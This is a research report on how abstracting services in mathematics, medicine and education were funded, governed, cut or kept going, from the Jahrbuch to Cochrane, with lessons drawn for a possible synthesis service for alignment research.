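The first major service in mathematics was the Jahrbuch über die Fortschritte der Mathematik (Yearbook on the Progress of Mathematics), which Carl Ohrtmann and Felix Müller founded in Berlin in 1868. Each volume collected reviews of all the mathematics published in one year. The founders hoped each volume would come out soon after its year ended, but this never happened. The volume for 1868 came out in 1871, the one for 1900 in 1902, and the one for 1924 in 1929.

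Bartle, in *A Brief History of the Mathematical Literature*, blames the delays on slow journals, slow reviewers and trouble with printers, all of which the First World War made worse. The format also made every delay worse, because the editors had promised a complete year and had to wait for the last journal to arrive and the last reviewer to finish. Even if a reviewer dealt with a January 1924 paper within a month, readers would not see the review until 1929. The number of reviewers grew from 16, all German, for the first volume to 153 for the 1924 volume, but this did not help much.

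By the late 1920s many mathematicians were frustrated by the wait for reviews in the Jahrbuch. Otto Neugebauer, a young professor at Göttingen, persuaded the publisher Julius Springer to start a journal that would print each review as soon as possible after the paper appeared. The first issue of Zentralblatt für Mathematik is dated 14 April 1931. It covered the same subject as the Jahrbuch and sorted papers in much the same way, and it soon became the field's main reviewing journal. The Jahrbuch continued until 1944, but by then few people relied on it.

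Springer's ownership of Zentralblatt became a problem in 1938. Neugebauer had left Nazi Germany for Copenhagen in 1934 and edited the journal from there, with several foundations paying for his position. According to the American Mathematical Society, he came under pressure to publish more reviews in German and by Germans, and someone told him that "emigrants" should no longer review the work of German mathematicians. After Fascist Italy stripped Tullio Levi-Civita, a Jewish geometer on the editorial committee, of his professorship, Springer dropped him from the committee without telling Neugebauer.

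As Pitcher recounts in *Mathematical Reviews*, a history of the journal that came next, Springer also wanted a binding written promise that no Jewish refugees would review for Zentralblatt. Springer was presumably under duress. Neugebauer and a number of the committee members, including all the Americans, resigned. Russian reviewers were already barred, and many others now refused to review, so Zentralblatt's coverage weakened. Zentralblatt published until November 1944 and resumed in June 1948.

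### Mathematical Reviews

In December 1938 the American Mathematical Society met to discuss what to do. One idea was to buy Zentralblatt, but Springer's representative, F. K. Schmidt, indicated that the German government's prestige required Zentralblatt to continue. G. D. Birkhoff suggested a cheaper plan in which clerks would produce a monthly classified list of papers and mathematicians would review only selected ones. He worried that full reviewing would use up the energy of young American researchers. The Society decided on full reviews anyway, and the first issue of Mathematical Reviews appeared in January 1940.

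The Carnegie Corporation gave $60,000 for *Mathematical Reviews* and the Rockefeller Foundation gave $12,000. Brown University, which had hired Neugebauer, provided the offices. The American Mathematical Society's secretary announced in *The Society Establishes a New Periodical* (1939) that the editors would receive no salaries and that the price would be "drastically below actual cost". A subscription cost $13 a year, or $6.50 for members of the supporting societies and $3.25 for reviewers.

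The journal did well at a subscription price of $13, which one mathematician had criticized as too low. Up to November 1944 it spent about $67,600 and took in about $61,500 from subscriptions and other sources, roughly nine-tenths of its costs, without counting gifts. The smaller donations more than covered the rest. The Society was able to keep the Carnegie money as an endowment, which is unusual for a start-up grant and gave the journal a reserve that no alignment synthesis seems to have had.

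Neugebauer brought Zentralblatt's author index with him from Europe on cards, and the American staff used it to check references. They also copied Zentralblatt's procedures, and Neugebauer's friendship with a Swiss mathematician kept German papers arriving during the war. At first this service also depended on one person, but the Society soon replaced him. His assistant, Willy Feller, took over the day-to-day work, followed by Ralph Boas in 1945. Boas and Feller shared a desk for the first few months and discussed everything in detail. Several later executive editors had had little to do with the journal before taking charge of it.

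Eventually the editors had to be paid. Boas asked for $4,000, which was what he was earning at Harvard. The Society thought this excessive but agreed because it had no other candidate. He was responsible for assigning papers, editing the reviews, proofreading, indexing and answering letters, and he once worked out that he read every review nine times.

From 1942 the Society elected a small editorial committee to set policy and recommend an executive editor, whom the Society's trustees then employed. Members served three-year terms and, by convention, no more than two of them. The elections were uncontested, and the committee's oversight could slip. In 1961 it learned that the journal had a new managing editor only after the fact, and it wondered in its annual report whether it still had a purpose. The committee supervised the journal more closely again once the office moved to Ann Arbor in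 1965, and one of its members came from the university there.

Volunteers still write the reviews. Boas hesitated before becoming a reviewer, but then found that he learned many interesting things he would otherwise have missed. But volunteers are hard to manage. Some had such bad handwriting that the staff had to copy out their reviews, and the editors never dared to complain in case these reviewers left, especially those who could read Russian.

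Recruitment is now partly automatic. When an editor handles a paper, the database shows whether any of its authors is not yet a reviewer, and the editor can send an invitation. People are supposed to have published several papers before becoming reviewers. This is a simple way to replace contributors who drift away, which was a problem for Shah. In *A service for mathematicians, by mathematicians* (Research Information, 2026), an interview, executive editor Edward Dunne said there were more than 27,000 reviewers. There are 72 employees, including 16 associate editors with research backgrounds in mathematics or a related field.

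The staff already numbered about 75 in the late 1980s. For a long time the number of mathematics articles grew by around 4% a year, doubling about every 18 years, and the same number of people have kept up mainly because computers took over the clerical work. In 1978 staff might type the details of a single paper as many as ten times, for record cards, review forms, the journal and its various indexes. The National Science Foundation funded an early attempt to automate the indexes in the late 1960s, but the staff did not have a complete computer system until about 1980. To clear a backlog, they printed almost 53,000 reviews in 1979, compared with the usual 34,000 to 38,000 a year in the years that followed. Dunne says that growth is now much faster than 4%, partly because of AI tools and paper mills, which are businesses that produce low-quality research.

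### zbMATH Open

Zentralblatt, which later became the database zbMATH, required a subscription until the end of 2020. An official evaluation in 2017 recommended opening it to everyone, and in 2019 the German federal and state governments agreed to pay for this. FIZ Karlsruhe, the publicly funded institute that produces the service, announced the agreement in *zbMATH Open* (2019). It has edited the free version, also called zbMATH Open, since January 2021 with the European Mathematical Society and the Heidelberg Academy of Sciences. The governments first provided a special grant, then made the funding permanent after a second evaluation.

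Opening the service to everyone took a lot of legal work. Its managers had to renegotiate contracts with many publishers, because a publisher may own the copyright in a paper's abstract. Springer's role as distributor also ended. Use grew quickly, from about 22 million searches a year under around 1,200 subscriptions to more than 32 million in 2021. Almost 1,200 people signed up as reviewers that year, about twice the usual number, and volunteers contributed 13% more reviews than in 2020. The pandemic may explain part of this, but people seem more willing to work without pay on something that anyone can read.

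By 2025 the database had about 8,000 reviewers and more than five million entries reaching back to 1868, according to FIZ Karlsruhe's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*. Staff added 133,975 entries that year. They also review past decisions about which journals to cover, and *Fraudulent Publishing in Mathematics* (2025) explains that they can stop covering a journal if its practices deteriorate.

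Free access has created extra work for the institute, which had to strengthen its defences against automated queries during part of 2025. It counted more than a billion visits and judged about 140 million of them to be human. Many of the rest were illegal automated queries, apparently driven largely by AI language models, and at times they made the website hard to use.

The funding is fairly secure but not guaranteed. FIZ Karlsruhe (2025) reported that in July 2025 the senate of the Leibniz Association, the research organisation to which the institute belongs, recommended that the governments keep paying. The next review is due in seven years, a long time compared with a typical project grant. The institute also helps CAS run STN, a commercial service for searching patents and scientific literature, so the best-known free abstracting service in mathematics shares a host with a paid one in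 chemistry.

| Service | Who paid | Who chose the editors | What contributors got | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Abstracts, 1907– | Members' dues, with a small fee from 1933; mainly subscribers after 1955 | American Chemical Society | Unclear for volunteers, who worked until 1994; salaries for staff | Unclear for abstracts; title list often ahead of the journals from 1961 |
| Chemisches Zentralblatt, 1830–1969 | Unclear | Presumably its sponsors, four of them by 1969 | Unclear | Unclear |
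| Jahrbuch, 1868–1944 | Unclear | Unclear after the founders | Unclear | Often two to five years |
| Zentralblatt, 1931–, now zbMATH Open | Subscribers until 2020; German governments since | Springer at first; now three institutions | Reviewers volunteer | Reviews printed as they came in; average unclear |
| Mathematical Reviews, 1940– | Foundations and subscribers, then mainly subscribers | Society's trustees, on the committee's recommendation | Cheap subscription at first; reviewers still volunteer | Usually ahead of Zentralblatt in 1949; backlog in the 1970s |

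### Did they last because users had to pay?

The surviving services may have lasted because each owned something its users could not do without, such as an index or a registry, and could charge for it. CAS fits this explanation well today. A drug company that wants to know whether anyone has already made a molecule needs the CAS Registry, and CAS can avoid the free-rider problem by refusing access to anyone who does not pay.

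The dates fit the explanation less well. Chemical Abstracts was 58 years old when the Registry came into full use, and had moved to break-even prices ten years earlier. Members received it free for its first 26 years. Mathematical Reviews had no copyright protection until 1960, because the Society decided in 1943 not to claim any. Anyone could have reprinted it, yet it ran at a modest profit for several years. The strongest evidence against the explanation is Chemisches Zentralblatt, which closed despite having indexes of authors, subjects, formulas and patents, so an index alone was evidently not enough to keep a service going.

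The survivors also had an owner that could find someone else to pay when the old source ran short. The American Chemical Society drew first on members, then on industry, and then on subscribers. Zentralblatt was paid for by Springer's customers and later by German taxpayers. At Mathematical Reviews, libraries and other institutions gradually came to pay a larger share, as Pitcher's figures show. If prices had risen only with inflation and the journal's size, a full subscription would have cost $2,730 in 1988 and a member's subscription $1,365. The actual prices were $3,275 and $393. This explanation is a little circular, since any service that survives must have found someone to pay for it. Five services are also too few to prove much. But besides providing money, the American societies and the German governments kept staff in place and appointed new editors, and none of the one-person alignment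 projects had anyone to do that.

Charging makes abstracts harder to find for people without a subscription, as the two defunct German services show. The Jahrbuch's reviews are now part of zbMATH Open, where anyone can search them. A Bavarian library has scanned Chemisches Zentralblatt and put it online for free, but Geiger, in *Chemisches Zentralblatt integrated in SciFinder-n*, describes the indexing as very basic. The good index is in SciFinder, which CAS sells, so a historian of chemistry without a subscription can read any page but will struggle to find the relevant ones.

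Before 2021, licences made it difficult for other researchers to link zbMATH's data to their own or to analyse it in bulk. Such restrictions may matter even more for an alignment synthesis that is supposed to be checkable, because an outsider would need that kind of access to test how a curator had selected the evidence. Many alignment researchers also work outside universities and have no library to buy a subscription for them. Cochrane has faced a similar trade-off between access and funding, since it has relied on subscriptions for much of its income.

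zbMATH Open shows that a service can stop charging and still pay its staff, as government-funded medical indexes also do. Mathematical Reviews has kept its paying customers for nearly six years beside a free rival, so a free service need not drive out a paid one either. But zbMATH Open is a weaker precedent for a new project than it looks. Subscribers had paid for it for almost 90 years before the governments took over, and by then it had millions of records, thousands of reviewers and a reputation among mathematicians everywhere. A new synthesis of alignment research would have to persuade a funder before it had any of these.

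## What happened to indexes that relied on one founder, foundation or government?

The first two publishers of *Index Medicus*, a monthly list of new medical books and articles, both lost money on it. In 1888 an editorial, *The Index Medicus*, asked doctors to subscribe before the second publisher gave up, and warned that if this index failed, nobody was likely to start another soon. The index stopped publication in 1899, and a foundation later revived it. The US government's National Library of Medicine now does the same job on a far larger scale with *PubMed*, which is free to use and lists more than 40 million citations.

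Other indexes ran into similar trouble and never recovered. Besides a final setback like a death, a war or a budget cut, they usually had an older weakness, such as having no reserve or nobody able to take over. Chemical Abstracts carried on when William Noyes gave it up after two years, so losing a founder doesn't always end an index.

### Index Medicus

John Shaw Billings was an army surgeon who ran the library of the US Surgeon-General's Office. According to *The road from manual to automatic semantic indexing of biomedical literature*, his interest in indexing may go back to 1859, when he spent a long time searching the medical literature for a thesis on the surgical treatment of epilepsy. He began preparing an index in 1874, and five years later he and his colleague Robert Fletcher launched the monthly *Index Medicus*. In their 1879 prospectus, they promised to list the titles of all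 new medical books and of valuable articles by subject, with a full index at the end of each year.

The government and a private publisher shared the costs. The government's library obtained medical journals from around the world, and Billings and Fletcher compiled the index from them. A publisher, first Frederick Leypoldt in New York and later George S. Davis in Detroit, printed and sold it. An 1895 notice, also titled *Index Medicus*, gave the price as $10 a year. Too few doctors paid, and in 1899 nobody was ready to cover the loss.

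A group in Paris tried to fill the gap with a *Bibliographia Medica*, which lasted three years. In 1903 the Carnegie Institution of Washington, a research foundation that Andrew Carnegie had set up the year before, began paying for a new series. Luckily, Billings was a trustee of the institution and had helped Carnegie plan it, a connection few editors can count on.

But the money would have been much less useful without the library. Its staff had gone on collecting and cataloguing journals at government expense, so Billings and Fletcher had lost only their printer. The library also employed Fielding Garrison, who kept the index going after Fletcher died in 1912 and Billings in 1913. In 1927 the index merged with a rival from the American Medical Association, which published the combined index until 1956. That year Congress turned the library into the National Library of Medicine, which started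 its own monthly *Index Medicus* in 1960 and opened PubMed to the public in the 1990s.

### The Concilium Bibliographicum

Herbert Haviland Field, an American zoologist from a rich family, founded the Concilium Bibliographicum in Zurich in 1895, at first with his own money. He set out to index all new work in zoology and related fields on cards. Every two weeks, subscribers received new cards, each with a full reference and a subject number. They filed the cards in a cabinet, which gave them one continuous index going back to 1895. Unlike readers of the Jahrbuch, they could look up a paper as soon as its card arrived.

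The system worked only while journals could reach Zurich and cards could reach subscribers. The First World War disrupted both and cut the Concilium's income. Field was still trying to rebuild it when he died in April 1921, aged 52. The Rockefeller Foundation then paid for several more years of work under the Zurich zoologist Johannes Strohl, but the grant was temporary and he never found a lasting replacement. By the late 1920s the foundation was also supporting Biological Abstracts, a new American service that covered all of biology, including zoology. The Concilium closed in 1940.

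The Concilium outlived Field by 19 years. Strohl could run the index but could not replace the money, because Field had been the main fundraiser as well as the director, and no society or university was obliged to pay after his death. *Index Medicus* also relied on a foundation for a time, but it had the support of a government library and a professional association willing to take it on. Zoologists still had an alternative to the Concilium in the *Zoological Record*, a British annual that began in 1864 and still exists under a commercial owner.

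### The International Catalogue of Scientific Literature

The Royal Society of London tried to share the work of indexing science among many countries. Its earlier Catalogue of Scientific Papers covered articles back to 1800. Joseph Henry of the Smithsonian Institution had suggested that project to British scientists in 1855 because he did not think the Smithsonian could afford it. In 1902 the Society replaced the earlier catalogue with the International Catalogue of Scientific Literature, a larger annual work covering all the main sciences.

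About 30 countries set up bureaus. Each bureau classified its own country's publications and sent the entries to a central office in London, which edited and printed them. Governments or academies generally paid for the bureaus. The London office, which every bureau relied on, had the least secure income because it depended on selling the volumes.

When war broke out in 1914, London lost contact with the bureau in Germany, then a leading scientific country, and lost many of its buyers. The Society kept publishing until 1921 but covered nothing published after 1914. The American bureau, at the Smithsonian, kept collecting entries well into the 1920s in case printing resumed, but it never did.

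The catalogue had thirty sponsors, but losing any large bureau left that country's papers unindexed, because nobody else was covering them. The arrangement would have been sturdier if two bureaus had each been able to do the other's work. Chemical Abstracts survived the same war with one owner, whose volunteers covered foreign journals themselves. The catalogue's printed volumes are still in libraries, and a company reprinted the set in 1968.

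### Three databases at York

The Centre for Reviews and Dissemination (CRD) at the University of York ran two databases similar to what alignment research lacks. For DARE, its staff searched for systematic reviews of health care, judged their quality and wrote short critical abstracts. For NHS EED, they did the same with economic evaluations, which compare a treatment's costs with its benefits. Both databases began in 1994. DARE held more than 13,000 appraised reviews, according to CRD's *News archive* (2015).

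They closed because Britain's National Institute for Health Research (NIHR), which distributes government money, stopped paying for both at the end of March 2015, eight years before it stopped funding Cochrane's British groups. CRD had already narrowed its appraisals in 2013 to concentrate on the health service's main priorities. It published a good retirement notice for each database, giving the reason and the dates of the last searches and records.

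In May 2015, CRD announced that the DARE abstracts were also available in PubMed. It later promised to keep both archives online until at least June 2025, and they were still online a year after that. But DARE has no appraisals of reviews from the past decade.

*Economic Evaluation in Global Perspective* gives some idea of what researchers lost with NHS EED. It drew on searches of 14 databases, which found 2,844 economic evaluations, 80% of them in NHS EED. Three of the surviving databases together contained 91%, and 7% appeared only in NHS EED or in HEED, a database from the commercial publisher Wiley that had closed at the end of 2014. So researchers can presumably still find most new evaluations by searching several databases, but they then have to judge the quality of each one themselves.

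CRD's third database did better. It held brief details of health technology assessments, reports that public agencies use to decide whether a treatment is worth paying for. By 2015 CRD was introducing a system that let the agencies upload their own records, and in 2018 their international network took over the database. Short records take little work to produce, which must have helped. The agencies also had a reason to keep the database going, since it publicised their reports. No group of outside contributors had a similar stake in DARE, whose abstracts judged other people's work.

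NIHR still supports CRD by funding PROSPERO, a register of planned systematic reviews, according to CRD's *Knowledge Centre*. So a curator can lose funding for one synthesis even while the same funder supports its other work.

### The National Guideline Clearinghouse

In July 2018 the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality closed the National Guideline Clearinghouse, a free website that had summarised medical guidelines for 20 years. The site accepted a guideline only if its developers could document the systematic review behind it. Healthcare Dive reported that the site had about 200,000 visitors a month and an operating budget of $1.2 million, or roughly 50 cents per visitor.

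The agency blamed funding cuts and gave about two months' notice of the shutdown. The website was paid for by a trust fund due to expire the following year, and the contract to run the site ended in 2018. The agency had looked for another host but found none. It kept the old records on a network drive that the public could not use. Fred Trotter, the founder of a health data company, had copied the guidelines before the shutdown, and The Hospitalist told readers where to find his copy.

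ECRI (2018), the nonprofit that had run the Clearinghouse under contract from the beginning, quickly announced that it would build its own version. It already had trained staff and long-standing relationships with the medical societies that write guidelines. It had planned to charge readers but opened the ECRI Guidelines Trust for free that November. The new site was at first much smaller than the Clearinghouse.

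By June 2026 the successor was also offline. ECRI describes the site as "temporarily unavailable" while it reworks the platform, and gives no date for its return. ECRI is still accepting guidelines from developers, so the site may return.

### ERIC and the American education agency

ERIC is the US Department of Education's online library of education research. About 14 million people a year used it, at a cost of $5.5 million. A contractor, AEM Corp, did nearly all the work, and a single federal employee, Erin Pollard Young, managed it. The department eliminated her job in March 2025. The Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, then let ERIC's funding run out on 23 April. Barshay (2025) reported that the government signed a much smaller contract the next day. Pollard Young had warned the press that week that the library was in danger, but it is unclear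 whether her warning influenced the decision.

Before leaving, she had worked out how to meet DOGE's demand to cut the budget by at least half. According to KQED, this meant dropping 45% of the journals and closing the public help desk. An official notice quoted by Illinois State University (2025) confirmed a cut of about that size, from roughly 1,200 sources to 700. It said that the selection was not based on subject matter and that all existing records would stay. VIU Library, at a Canadian university, noted that several Canadian titles were dropped. It also told readers about a backup search through the Internet Archive and a list of dropped journals that volunteers were compiling.

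Cutting part of an index can mislead readers more than closing it. Anyone who opens DARE can see that it ended in 2015, but someone who searches ERIC still gets recent papers and may not realise that about 500 sources are missing. So an index should also post a notice when it stops covering a single journal.

ProQuest, a commercial database company, has offered a partial replacement. According to an announcement reposted by Boletín SciELO México, its index will include all of ERIC's data and most of the journals ERIC covered. This is possible because others can copy ERIC's records. However, many teachers do not have access to a library that subscribes to ProQuest.

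ERIC's parent agency, the Institute of Education Sciences, lost much more. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reported in *Institute of Education Sciences* (1 December 2026) that the Education Department cut 170 of the institute's 192 staff in 2025 and ended 108 contracts without consulting the institute's acting director. The cuts also affected the What Works Clearinghouse, which reviews the evidence for teaching programmes, and it is unclear how much of that work has resumed.

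By September 2025 the institute had found that it lacked people with skills it needed. It hired at least nine people, at least seven of them former employees. GAO says the institute still has no strategic plan. Education Week (2026) reported in July that the White House and members of the House of Representatives had both proposed further large cuts to the institute's funding. ERIC has survived, but at the reduced size and with no assurance about next year.

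| Index | Trigger | Weakness | What became of the data | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index Medicus | Publisher's losses, 1899 | No reserve | The library kept its journals and catalogue | Continues as part of PubMed |
| Concilium Bibliographicum | War; Field's death, 1921 | No permanent funder after Field | Subscribers kept their cards | Closed in 1940 |
| International Catalogue | War, 1914 | London office relied on sales; no substitute for a lost bureau | Printed volumes, reprinted in 1968 | Closed |
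| DARE and NHS EED | NIHR's decision, 2015 | One funder | Online archive; DARE abstracts also in PubMed | Archived, without updates |
| National Guideline Clearinghouse | Budget cut, 2018 | Expiring fund and contract; no second host arranged | Official copy closed to the public; a volunteer's copy online | Closed; successor offline |
| ERIC | DOGE's cuts, 2025 | One funder and one federal manager | No records deleted; outside copies exist | Running with far fewer sources |

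### Is public funding safer?

PubMed is the best argument for public funding. Commercial publishers lost money on *Index Medicus* for 20 years, and the US government has paid for it and its successors since 1960 without charging readers of PubMed. But for most of the first half of the twentieth century, a foundation and a professional association kept the index going, while the government provided a library that it wanted for other reasons.

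The closures show that a publicly funded index can be easy to cut even when it is cheap and popular. DARE, the Clearinghouse and ERIC all ran on grants or contracts that somebody had to renew. An official who needs savings can let a small contract lapse without persuading anyone that the work is useless. Closing PubMed would be much harder, because indexing is one of the main jobs of a library that Congress created and a vast number of people use PubMed every day. Legal duties also help, though perhaps not much, since GAO found that some of the cancelled education contracts were for studies the law requires.

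Private funding looks no safer than public funding. Wiley could charge for HEED but still closed it, three months before public money for NHS EED ran out. Field's own money and a large foundation's grant were not enough to secure the Concilium. Commercial closures also get less press than government ones, so they are easier to overlook.

The source of the money probably matters less than how long it is promised for and what happens when it ends. The German governments that pay for zbMATH Open will review it again in seven years. The Clearinghouse's users had two months' warning and then waited four months for a replacement. The Clearinghouse cost $1.2 million a year, so a reserve of about $400,000 would have covered that wait. Government offices usually cannot carry unspent money forward, but universities, societies and charities often can, which is a reason to have one of them run a synthesis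 even when the state pays for it. Even so, the University of York needed a second funder for DARE. A new synthesis of alignment research would probably start in a similar position, with one modest grant and one office.

### A second PubMed

PubMed also depends on one government, and since 2025 ZB MED, a German library in Cologne, has been trying to build an alternative called OLSPub. Existing European services such as Europe PMC copy PubMed's records. If the United States stopped indexing, they would keep the old records but stop receiving new ones from PubMed. OLSPub would collect titles and abstracts directly from publishers, and ZB MED also plans to publish the software. ZB MED (2025) pointed out in a September presentation that none of the existing alternatives are open source, which makes it hard for a community to take one over if its funder leaves.

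The German Research Foundation declined to fund OLSPub in November 2025. According to ZB MED's *Plan B for OLSPub* (2025), the reviewers considered the project highly relevant and technically sound but wanted better governance and more involvement from international partners. The library said it had written the proposal very quickly because the matter was urgent. It had already applied to another of the foundation's programmes, for protecting data at risk.

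In February 2026, ZB MED's OLSPub project still had no public funding, and the library began asking for donations, with a target of €2 million. ZB MED's *Uniting to Protect Medical Knowledge* (2026) says the library eventually wants an independent European body to govern the database. By September, its *Acknowledgment of our Supporters for the OLSPub-Project* listed about 30 donors, including a pharmacy, a dental practice and the library's scientific director. Others gave anonymously, and the library has not said how much it has raised.

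The plan has three six-month stages. ZB MED (2026) budgets €600,000 for the first, to bring in ten publishers; €800,000 for the second, to add subject tags; and €600,000 for the third, to finish with a working public service. It is unclear who would pay to run the service after that.

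## How is Cochrane funded and governed, and what happened when a main funder left?

NIHR, the British funder whose decision closed DARE in 2015, stopped paying for Cochrane's British editorial teams at the end of March 2023. Cochrane had 52 editorial teams worldwide in 2022 and 30 a year later. It is still publishing, mainly because its central charity relies on subscriptions, not NIHR's money, though many of the people who prepared the reviews depended on NIHR. Cochrane published 410 new and updated reviews in 2023, 280 in 2024 and 295 in 2025.

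### A charity and a network it does not employ

The charity, registered in England, employs the central staff and runs the Cochrane Library, the online collection where the reviews appear. Universities and hospitals host the rest of the network, and each group must raise its own money, mainly from governments and other charities. At the end of 2024, 28 review groups each helped authors write reviews in one area of medicine, and 133 geographic groups in 55 countries trained authors and promoted the reviews locally.

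Cochrane's Danish group is part of a research centre at the University of Southern Denmark. The centre had 21 staff at the end of 2025. According to Cochrane Denmark's *Annual Report 2025*, the head of the centre answers to a university department and follows an agreement with Cochrane on Cochrane matters. Cochrane therefore gets help from people it doesn't have to pay, but it can't order them to drop one review for a more urgent one.

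Cochrane doesn't pay most of its authors. Some write reviews as part of a job or a degree, and many cover their own costs. Cochrane estimates that their work would cost tens of millions of pounds a year at commercial rates. Authors do get a paper in a well-cited medical journal, which Cochrane publishes. That probably helps a career more than an abstract in Chemical Abstracts or a summary in the Alignment Newsletter did.

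### The board and the expulsion of Peter Gøtzsche

Cochrane had 10,503 members at the end of 2024. They elect most of the trustees on its governing board, and the board appoints the others, including the chair. Trustees serve for three years and the chair for two, and they can serve one further term. Nobody may serve more than eight years without a break of at least three. The elections are competitive, unlike those for the committee that oversaw Mathematical Reviews. Three trustees stood for a second term in 2024, and only one won.

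The charity has also coped with frequent changes of leadership, with three people running it between the start of 2022 and the middle of 2025. When the editor in chief replaced the previous chief executive, Toby Lasserson filled in as editor. Rupa Sarkar had taken over from him by April 2026.

Elections and term limits did not prevent a crisis in September 2018, when the board expelled Peter Gøtzsche, one of its elected members, by six votes to five with one abstention. Gøtzsche, a Danish physician, had helped to found Cochrane and ran its Nordic centre in Copenhagen. Four other trustees resigned in protest, calling the expulsion disproportionate. Two appointed trustees then stepped down to keep the balance between appointed and elected members, so the board lost seven people within days.

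The board said it expelled Gøtzsche for years of disruptive behaviour, not for his scientific opinions. Gøtzsche said Cochrane was punishing him for criticism. He had accused its managers of running it from the top down and getting too close to the drug industry, and had recently co-written an attack on its review of vaccines against human papillomavirus. He still disputes the decision. In *Cochrane Admitted Guilt for Defamation*, an openly partisan account published by the Brownstone Institute, he writes that leading journals condemned the expulsion and that Cochrane has never expelled anyone else. He also cites the editor of the BMJ, a medical journal, who thought the underlying disagreement was about how close to industry is too close.

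An outsider can't easily tell which side was right about his conduct. But the board handled the case badly in at least one way: trustees had to judge a colleague some of them had been arguing with, and they decided the matter by a one-vote margin. An independent panel might have reached the same decision with less damage. People who assess alignment research will also disagree about how close to be to AI companies, so a new organisation would benefit from deciding in advance who hears complaints against a trustee.

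At least two of the four people who resigned in protest have since worked with Cochrane. Joerg Meerpohl won a seat on the board again in 2024, and Gerald Gartlehner is now lead author on the protocol for Cochrane's study of AI tools in reviewing.

### Who pays

Cochrane spent £10.6 million in 2024 and took in £10.5 million, according to its *Trustees’ Report and Financial Statements* for that year. Libraries, governments and other customers paid £11.7 million for licences to the Cochrane Library, and its publisher, Wiley, paid Cochrane £7.0 million of this in royalties. Trusts and grants supplied only £151,000. Most alignment syntheses that have had any funding have instead relied on a grant and had no paying customers.

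Publishing made up about 70% of the charity's turnover in 2024, down from nearly 80% the year before. Most of the change came from a large conference in Prague, which also cost a lot to run, so the drop overstates Cochrane's progress towards a wider range of income. Cochrane also sells software and training to reviewers outside its network, and writes reviews on commission. Each of these brought in a little over £500,000.

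The accounts leave out the groups' own funding, which Cochrane estimates at £10–15 million a year. Cochrane says it based this estimate on historic reports, and it gave the same range for 2023 and 2024, so the figure may not account for the loss of the British money. On any of these figures, subscriptions pay for well under half of the work on the reviews, once the authors' unpaid time is counted.

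Cochrane also held £4.8 million in free reserves at the end of 2024, enough for 5.5 months of spending and well above its own minimum of £2.6 million. Regular income has helped it save. The Charity Commission's *Financial history THE COCHRANE COLLABORATION* shows that its income rose every year from 2021 to 2024, from £7.7 million to £10.5 million, so it was growing while the British groups lost their funding. The board reviewed a draft of the 2025 accounts in April 2026.

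### How the British funding ended

Britain had been an unusually generous supporter. In 2014, NIHR was funding 20 review groups, according to *The impact of Cochrane Systematic Reviews* (Bunn, Trivedi and colleagues, 2014). In August 2021, it told the British groups that the Department of Health and Social Care had decided to end all their funding. The department used a break point in their contract at the end of March 2023. The groups had about 19 months' notice, compared with two months for users of the National Guideline Clearinghouse, and Cochrane thanked NIHR for giving them so long.

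Cochrane used the time to redesign how it produces reviews. In February 2022 the board approved a plan to move away from the 52 review groups over three to five years and to edit every review centrally. The trustees promised not to disrupt groups that still had stable funding. They expected many of the British groups to close in 2023, according to Cochrane's *Trustees’ Report and Financial Statements* (2022).

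Only 30 review groups were still active in 2023, and 28 in 2024. Most of the 22 that disappeared in the first year were probably British, since NIHR had once supported 20 groups, but the exact number is unclear. Cochrane later stepped back from phasing out the remaining groups. In a message headed "Review Groups will play a key part in Cochrane's evidence synthesis model", it admitted that the situation was more complicated than its original plan had allowed for.

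Cochrane UK, in Oxford, had a separate contract. It was the first of the geographic groups and had existed for 30 years. Its director, Martin Burton, was already due to leave in September 2023 to run a Cambridge college. That year Cochrane announced that NIHR's contract would end in March 2024 and that it would look for another funder and host. No replacement took over in time. Cochrane UK said goodbye to readers of its blog, Evidently Cochrane, after more than 11 years and almost 700 posts, and told them when and why the centre would close. The central staff took on at least one of its jobs, tracking which medical guidelines cite Cochrane reviews.

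The groups also lost their formal role in advising Cochrane's board, which they had held through a council of representatives since 2016. After an outside review of Cochrane's governance, the board and the council agreed to close the council at the end of 2023, before anyone had worked out what should replace it. Cochrane's membership also fell, from 13,883 at the end of 2022 to 10,825 a year later, although it is unclear why.

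Some contributors still feel shut out. In an August 2026 editorial for Cochrane, Sarkar wrote that she hears complaints about centralisation, opaque decisions and distance from the centre. Cochrane has good reason to worry about this because it relies on unpaid work worth tens of millions of pounds. That autumn it appointed its first Chief Community Officer to manage relations with the network.

Britain may soon have a Cochrane centre again. Cochrane's leaders discussed the need for one in Lisbon in October 2025. Cochrane's *Governing Board update April 2026* (2026) reports that Jan Clarkson and Anne Marie Glenny, who work with its oral health group at the University of Manchester, presented a plan to set one up there. It is unclear who would pay for it. The centre would be a geographic group, so it could train British authors, but it would not directly replace the review groups that used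 to help with their manuscripts.

### One editorial office in place of many

Under the old system, a review group helped authors plan and write a review and then judged whether it was good enough to publish. An editor who has spent two years helping with a review may find it hard to reject. Cochrane told the groups that central editing would separate the two jobs and make the process simpler. Central editing also gave authors whose group had closed somewhere to send their work.

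The new office, called the Central Editorial Service, soon had more work than it could handle. It received 645 submissions in 2023, including protocols, reviews and updates. Cochrane's *Trustees’ Report and Financial Statements* for 2023 credits the successful transfer of editing for a rise in output to 410 reviews, but a year later Cochrane blamed the office's workload for a fall to 280. Some of the 2023 reviews were probably already close to publication when their groups closed, which would have made the transfer look easier than it was.

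| Year | New and updated reviews | Active review groups | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 507 | Unclear | NIHR gives notice in August |
| 2022 | 343, first reported as 195 | 52 | Board approves central editing |
| 2023 | 410 | 30 | NIHR funding for the groups ends in March |
| 2024 | 280 | 28 | Central office handles all new submissions from May; Cochrane UK closes |
| 2025 | 295 | Unclear | Waiting times fall |

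The loss of British money cannot explain the whole decline. Output had already fallen in 2022, while the groups still had their funding, and Cochrane said then that it was changing its editorial process and concentrating on relevance and quality. *Analysis of Cochrane systematic reviews*, which covers 1998 to 2024, also finds a recent decline in publications and citations. The size of the 2022 fall is uncertain. Cochrane first reported 195 reviews for that year and then, a year later, 343, and it is unclear which count is comparable with the 507 for 2021.

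Authors waited a median of 23.3 weeks for a first decision in 2024. The office received 468 new submissions that year and made 451 final decisions, so it barely kept up with new work and did not clear the backlog. Cochrane spent about £254,000 more on the office than in 2023. That is little compared with the £10–15 million that the groups were supposed to be raising, which suggests that the groups had been doing a lot of editing at no cost to the charity.

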